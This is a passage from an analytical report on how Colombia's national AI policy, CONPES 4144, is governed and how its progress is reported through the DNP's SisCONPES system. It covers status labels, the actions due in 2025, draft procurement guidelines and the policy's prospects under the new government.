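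*Retos regulatorios para la Gobernanza de la IA en Colombia* (2025), an agenda from Universidad Externado de Colombia, lists a talk on governance shared among many groups by a speaker from the Open Government Partnership, an international initiative for more open government. A panel was then to review CONPES 4144 and discuss the principles and functions of such a system. The panel was to include the DNP's director of digital development, the head of the communications regulator, the civil society organisation Fundación Corona and the university itself. In the last hour, participants were to draft a model legal instrument for governing AI.

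The agenda suggests what the organisers considered unsettled but does not record what the speakers concluded. It lists the DNP in the opening and on the panel, but no speakers from Dapre, which leads the governance model, or from MinTIC or MinCiencias. Officials from these three institutions may have attended, but the people publicly presenting ideas for the model were mostly from outside the institution responsible for it.

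By March 2026 the Mesa Multiactor had held twelve sessions with more than 500 participants. It considers this kind of forum especially useful in Colombia because so many bills touch on AI; a database at the Universidad de los Andes listed 28 then before Congress. A broad forum can expose duplication and involve people the policy affects, but it has no power to settle disputes between ministries, so it cannot replace a decision within the government.

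ESAP (2026), Colombia's public administration school, wrote in March that gaps remained in how institutions coordinated the policy's implementation. This remark comes from a short summary of CONPES 4144 and may largely repeat the policy's own diagnosis, so it is weak evidence of a new failure.

There is still a good case for spreading the leads across sectors. CONPES 4144 treats AI as a general-purpose technology that requires many institutions to take part. The mines ministry knows the electricity market better than MinTIC does, and the SIC already receives reports of personal data breaches. Giving each body its own action also places responsibility with the institutions that have the legal powers and the budget. A single AI authority would still need these institutions' data, staff and cooperation, and it could become a bottleneck for small projects such as a library plan.

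Institutions that know their sector do not necessarily know AI. CONPES 4144 reports that only 1,119 of 5,034 public bodies said in 2022 that they had used AI in digital innovation, and it warns that these were self-assessments. MinTIC's technical help programme could make up for some of this inexperience, but it does not start until 2026, by which time 22 of the 26 sector projects under use and adoption were due to have begun.

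Spreading leadership across institutions works much better for the museum recommendations or the road-safety evaluation than for computing. Poor recommendations from the cultures ministry would mostly harm its own field, but four institutions planning computing capacity separately can duplicate purchases or build incompatible systems, even if each completes its own action as written.

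## How progress is reported and what the record shows

Twice a year, the lead bodies must report to the DNP on the physical progress of their actions (how much of each action's product is done) and the financial progress (how much of its money they have spent). The DNP consolidates the reports, and in section 6 of the policy CONPES also asks it to publicise the results.

### Eight reports or twelve

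The first report counts progress up to a cut-off date in June 2025, and the closing report counts progress up to 31 December 2030. The text of section 5.4 gives eight half-yearly reports, but the timetable below it lists twelve cut-offs, one every June and December. The eighth cut-off falls in December 2028, so twelve must be right if follow-up is to last until 2030.

Three cut-offs had passed by early December 2026. The fourth, at the end of the month, will be the most informative so far because 48 of the 106 actions should be complete by then. By a count of section 5.3, 19 were due by the end of 2025 and another 29 are due by the end of 2026.

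At least one entity started after June 2025. In its follow-up report for the second half of that year, the Ministerio del Deporte (sport ministry) marks the first half as "not applicable" for CONPES 4144 and gives 15 October 2025 as the start date. That date may apply only to the ministry's own action.

### How a report passes through SisCONPES

The DNP has run SisCONPES since 2016. A detailed account of the system comes from Martínez Mejía, in *El Seguimiento de las Políticas Públicas en Colombia*, an undergraduate paper written during an internship in the DNP's CONPES Group, the team that gives reports their final approval. Each action's report goes through five steps:

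1. The department in charge of the action enters its progress and spending.
2. The entity's planning office checks that the information is consistent.
3. The planning office of the institution that heads the sector compares the report with the action plan and the sector's objectives.
4. The DNP directorate that deals with the sector examines the method and the quality of the report.
5. The CONPES Group approves or rejects it.

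Another DNP directorate, the one that leads on the policy as a whole, adds a written assessment of progress and difficulties.

If a reviewer rejects a report, the entity corrects it and sends it through every stage again. After a second rejection, the entity must wait for the next half-yearly cycle. Only reports that pass every stage count towards the policy's published progress, so a faulty report can keep finished work out of the figures for six months.

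This happened to the sport ministry under the national care policy. The ministry provided psychosocial support to athletes with caring duties 61 times in the first half of 2025 and 88 times in the second. The DNP rejected its report because the ministry should have entered the running total of 149. Because this was the second rejection, the ministry could not correct the number until the first report of 2026.

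An entity that does not report is labelled as such, and its action adds nothing to the total for that period. Martínez Mejía describes no fine or automatic budget cut, which is consistent with the decree on the council, which sets no penalties.

### What the labels and percentages mean

IDEAM, the state institute for hydrology, meteorology and environmental studies, has no named role in CONPES 4144 but reports on other policies through the same system. The *Informe de seguimiento CONPES* (2026), by IDEAM's internal auditors, sets out the DNP's status labels.

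| Label | June cut-off | December cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Up to date | At least 50% of the year's target | 100% of the year's target |
| On alert | 25–49% of the year's target | Not used |
| Delayed | Under 25%, or past its end date and unfinished | Under 100% of the year's target |
| Without approval | Reported, but did not pass every review | Same |
| Without report | Nothing reported | Same |

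The labels measure progress against the target for the year, so an action can be "up to date" when most of the work remains. The June and December labels are also hard to compare. The sport ministry lists among its improvements that it no longer had any "on alert" actions in the second half of 2025, but no action can have that label in December.

A percentage for the whole policy would also depend on the weight given to each action. The action plan ranks actions by importance, but Martínez Mejía gives no formula for turning those ranks into a total. Suppose a set of museum recommendations is 100 percent complete and a computing strategy is 10 percent complete. Their simple average is 55 percent, but their weighted average is 19 percent if the strategy gets nine tenths of the weight.

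### Known weaknesses

Martínez Mejía found that entities apply different reporting criteria and that their information is sometimes late or poor. Martínez Mejía describes these findings as preliminary, but IDEAM's auditors found similar problems. Their report covers 21 actions in four departments, and IDEAM had reported on all of them. By a count of the report's entries, only four actions were up to date at the end of 2025, while 11 were delayed and six lacked approval.

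Some of the errors came from the reviewers. In the first half of 2025, IDEAM's planning office mistakenly repeated the previous period's percentage for an action, and the DNP made the same kind of mistake in the second half. Another report failed because of an error at the environment ministry. The auditors also found that the DNP had rejected one action's report twice in a row without IDEAM's management committees issuing an early warning or making a decision.

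The DNP leads ten actions in CONPES 4144 and heads the planning sector, so under the ordinary procedure its own staff carry out every step of the review of those actions. It also reviews the procurement agency's two actions as head of that agency's sector. Separate teams within the DNP can still catch each other's mistakes, and outside auditors can examine the results. But IDEAM's auditors found the DNP's copying error by comparing two institutions' reports, and no second institution reports on the DNP's own actions.

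### The progress figures available

A consolidated figure from the DNP would be the best measure of the policy's progress, but web and news searches found none. In a Semana column published on 25 August 2026, *Colombia tiene documentos sobre IA, lo que no tiene es una política*, Harold Castilla Devoz wrote that there was no public progress report on CONPES 4144. SisCONPES may still contain a consolidated figure, since the searches did not cover its consultation section, which has statistics and charts.

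The planning sector's reports to Congress are another possible source, but Sector Planeación Nacional (2025) issued its 2024–2025 report in August 2025, too early to show which actions met their end-of-year deadline.

The sport ministry's report does contain figures for one action, a national sports information system that is to include AI. The ministry numbers it 6.29, which fits the count of 29 actions under the sixth objective. It gives three different percentages for the same cut-off, December 2025:

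- **100 percent** is the action's "general" progress and appears to measure it against the target for 2025.
- **10 percent** is cumulative progress towards the complete system, which is due in 2030.
- **40 percent** is the figure for CONPES 4144 in the ministry's summary table. The ministry does not explain it, but it equals the action's target for 2026, so it may be a copying error.

The 10 percent figure, the most informative of the three, represents the first milestone, an assessment of what the system needs and how it might use AI. The ministry collected requirements from its departments and turned them into 103 approved "user stories", short descriptions of what people need the software to do. It also worked on the data model and technical architecture, with AI to be added later.

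The Ministerio del Deporte reported paying 1,521 million pesos, about 371,000 dollars at the February 2025 exchange rate, to RENATA, a national academic technology network. The ministry counted this as 100 percent financial progress because it had paid everything due under their agreement. That does not mean it had spent the action's whole budget to 2030. The agreement's number dates it to 2024, before the council approved the policy, so CONPES 4144 probably did not prompt the project.

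The ministry does not state whether the DNP approved this report. The date of the agreement could be a problem, since the DNP rejected one of the ministry's reports under the care policy partly because some of the evidence predated that policy.

In December 2025, 17.6 percent of the ministry's actions across all the CONPES documents it follows were up to date, 29.4 percent were delayed, 44.1 percent lacked approval and 8.8 percent had no report. More than half therefore had no validated progress for that period. If other entities had similar results, a consolidated figure for the AI policy would understate the work they had done.

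### The actions due in 2025

MinTIC, MinCiencias, the DNP and Dapre lead 18 of the 19 actions with a 2025 deadline. The data protection authority (SIC) leads the other one.

| Lead entity | Actions due by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| MinTIC (7) | Synthetic data guide; open data strategy; rules for internet projects by certain spectrum users; advice on regional data governance; new duties for data administrators; information security and privacy model; model of minimum digital security capacities |
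| MinCiencias (6) | Expert council; recommendations for private organisations; technology transfer strategy; proposal on tax benefits; AI research strategies for the bioeconomy and for renewable energy |
| DNP (3) | Foresight strategy; public analytics network; promotion of the tool for mapping informal settlements |
| Dapre (2) | Governance model; ethical rules for public bodies |
| SIC (1) | Comparative study of data protection law |

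The next table covers five of these actions and the procurement guidelines due in 2026. "Not checked" means that no one searched for the finished product, so it does not indicate failure. The other 14 actions due in 2025 were not checked either.

| Action | Related work | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Governance model | Public discussion in May 2025 | Not checked |
| Expert council | Draft resolution from 2024 | Not checked |
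| Ethical rules for public bodies | The Presidency's guide to responsible AI use | Not checked |
| Public analytics network | Renadia, a DNP network | Possibly delivered |
| Synthetic data guide | None identified | Not checked |
| Procurement guidelines | A study and a draft guide, both from 2026 | In progress, if the draft is the intended product |

The analytics network has the closest match. Under CONPES 4144, the DNP was to set up a collaborative network for public-sector data analytics, in alliance with existing networks. ESAP describes Renadia, the National Data Analytics Network, as a DNP initiative that brings people together to share knowledge and successful projects, reduce skills gaps between regions and sectors, and prevent duplicated work. Renadia fits most of the action's description, but ESAP does not connect it to the action or mention alliances with existing networks. It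 could also be an older network that the DNP has continued.

The Presidency's guide is a weaker match for the action on ethical rules. Dapre may have submitted it as that action's product, but the similar subject and partners are not enough to show that it did.

### The procurement guidelines

The procurement agency, Colombia Compra Eficiente, has until the end of 2026 to write and publicise legal guidelines for buying technology that includes AI. In July it published *Diagnóstico sobre la Contratación Pública de Soluciones Tecnológicas que incorporan Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), which cites CONPES 4144. Its newsletter for the same month, *Boletín Radar CP* (2026), lists a "study" on AI. If that study is the *Diagnóstico*, the agency apparently regarded it as research rather than guidance.

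A draft guide followed on 27 November, according to El Espectador's *Gobierno busca integrar la IA a la contratación estatal* (2026). Pulzo's *Colombia propone guía para regular el uso de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that public bodies, academics and citizens have until 10 December to comment. The agency then has three weeks to finish and publicise the guide by the policy's deadline.

The guide may not be what CONPES asked for. The action is about products the state buys, such as a hospital system with an AI component, but both news reports describe a guide to using AI in public contracting itself. Pulzo mentions human supervision of that use. An official could follow rules on using AI to compare bids and still have no guidance on what to require from an AI supplier. The final guide could cover both subjects, which would fulfil the action much more clearly.

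### The change of government

Abelardo de la Espriella became president in August 2026, so December's cut-off is the first under his government. In his inaugural speech he promised to prioritize education in AI, programming, data science and robotics. Castilla noted in Semana that the speech contained no figure, target or budget for this.

On 18 September President De la Espriella named David Vélez, co-founder of the digital bank Nu, as an unpaid adviser on AI. *David Vélez será asesor ad honorem del Gobierno para impulsar la IA* (Murcia, 2026) reports that the appointment is meant to help build a smaller, more efficient and more modern state. De la Espriella also wants to use AI to transform education and direct social programmes to the people who need them. His larger ambition is to make Colombia the first "AI-native" country in Latin America, according to *De La Espriella proyecta convertir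 a Colombia en el primer país* (Radio Santa Fe, 2026).

Vélez and his team are to present a project that would turn this vision into a "state policy", a Colombian term for a policy meant to outlast a single government. Radio Santa Fe's account of the announcement does not mention CONPES 4144. The project could use the existing plan, replace it or run alongside it. The vision and the existing plan both include education and better public services, but none of the plan's 106 actions is meant to shrink the state.

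I have not checked whether the council has amended or replaced the AI policy since August. A change of president does not in itself cancel a CONPES document, so the policy probably still applies. The procurement agency's draft guide shows that at least some work on AI has continued under the new government. Semana's October 2026 opinion column *La IA ya entró a la universidad; el país, todavía no* still describes the CONPES as a step the country has taken, but this is weak evidence of its official status.

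The government could also leave the policy in force but neglect it. Vélez leads none of the plan's actions and, as an outside adviser, cannot order a ministry to finish one. But ministers who expect a new AI project from the president have less reason to spend scarce money on the old plan. Any neglect might take time to show up in the reports. IDEAM's planning office published its report on the second half of 2025 only around June 2026. With a similar delay, the first results under the new government would appear in mid-2027.

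### Documents or a policy

Castilla argues more broadly in Semana that Colombia has AI documents but no AI policy. In his view, a policy requires decisions and the money to carry them out, not just description. He acknowledges that Colombia has CONPES 4144, a government ethical framework, a readiness assessment done with UNESCO and a law, Ley 2502. He contrasts these with the bill to regulate AI, which failed once and was still in its first debate in May 2026. Congress passed one of ten bills in the 2024–2025 legislature and shelved the other nine.

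Most of the products found so far support him, including a design for a sports information system, a study of procurement and a draft guide. Renadia, which brings people together, is the exception. But many of the plan's actions require only a document, so publishing one can complete the action as written. The failed bills are also weak evidence about the plan's progress, because CONPES cannot make Congress pass a law.

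CONPES 4144 assigns each action to an institution and sets a deadline, so Castilla overstates his case if he means that it decided nothing. His point about money is better supported, because the sport ministry has made payments, but under an agreement that apparently came before the policy.

His complaint about schools would remain even if the ministries completed every action. He wants the education ministry to issue a binding rule on the use of AI in classrooms. The plan instead provides for teaching strategies, recommendations on testing digital skills, and a section on AI in a document about safe technology use.

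His strongest point is that there is no accessible progress report. The DNP already collects figures and evidence every six months, so it could publish a list of the 106 actions with their approved progress and links to the finished products. Without such a list, a citizen who wants to know whether the expert council exists has to search institution by institution.
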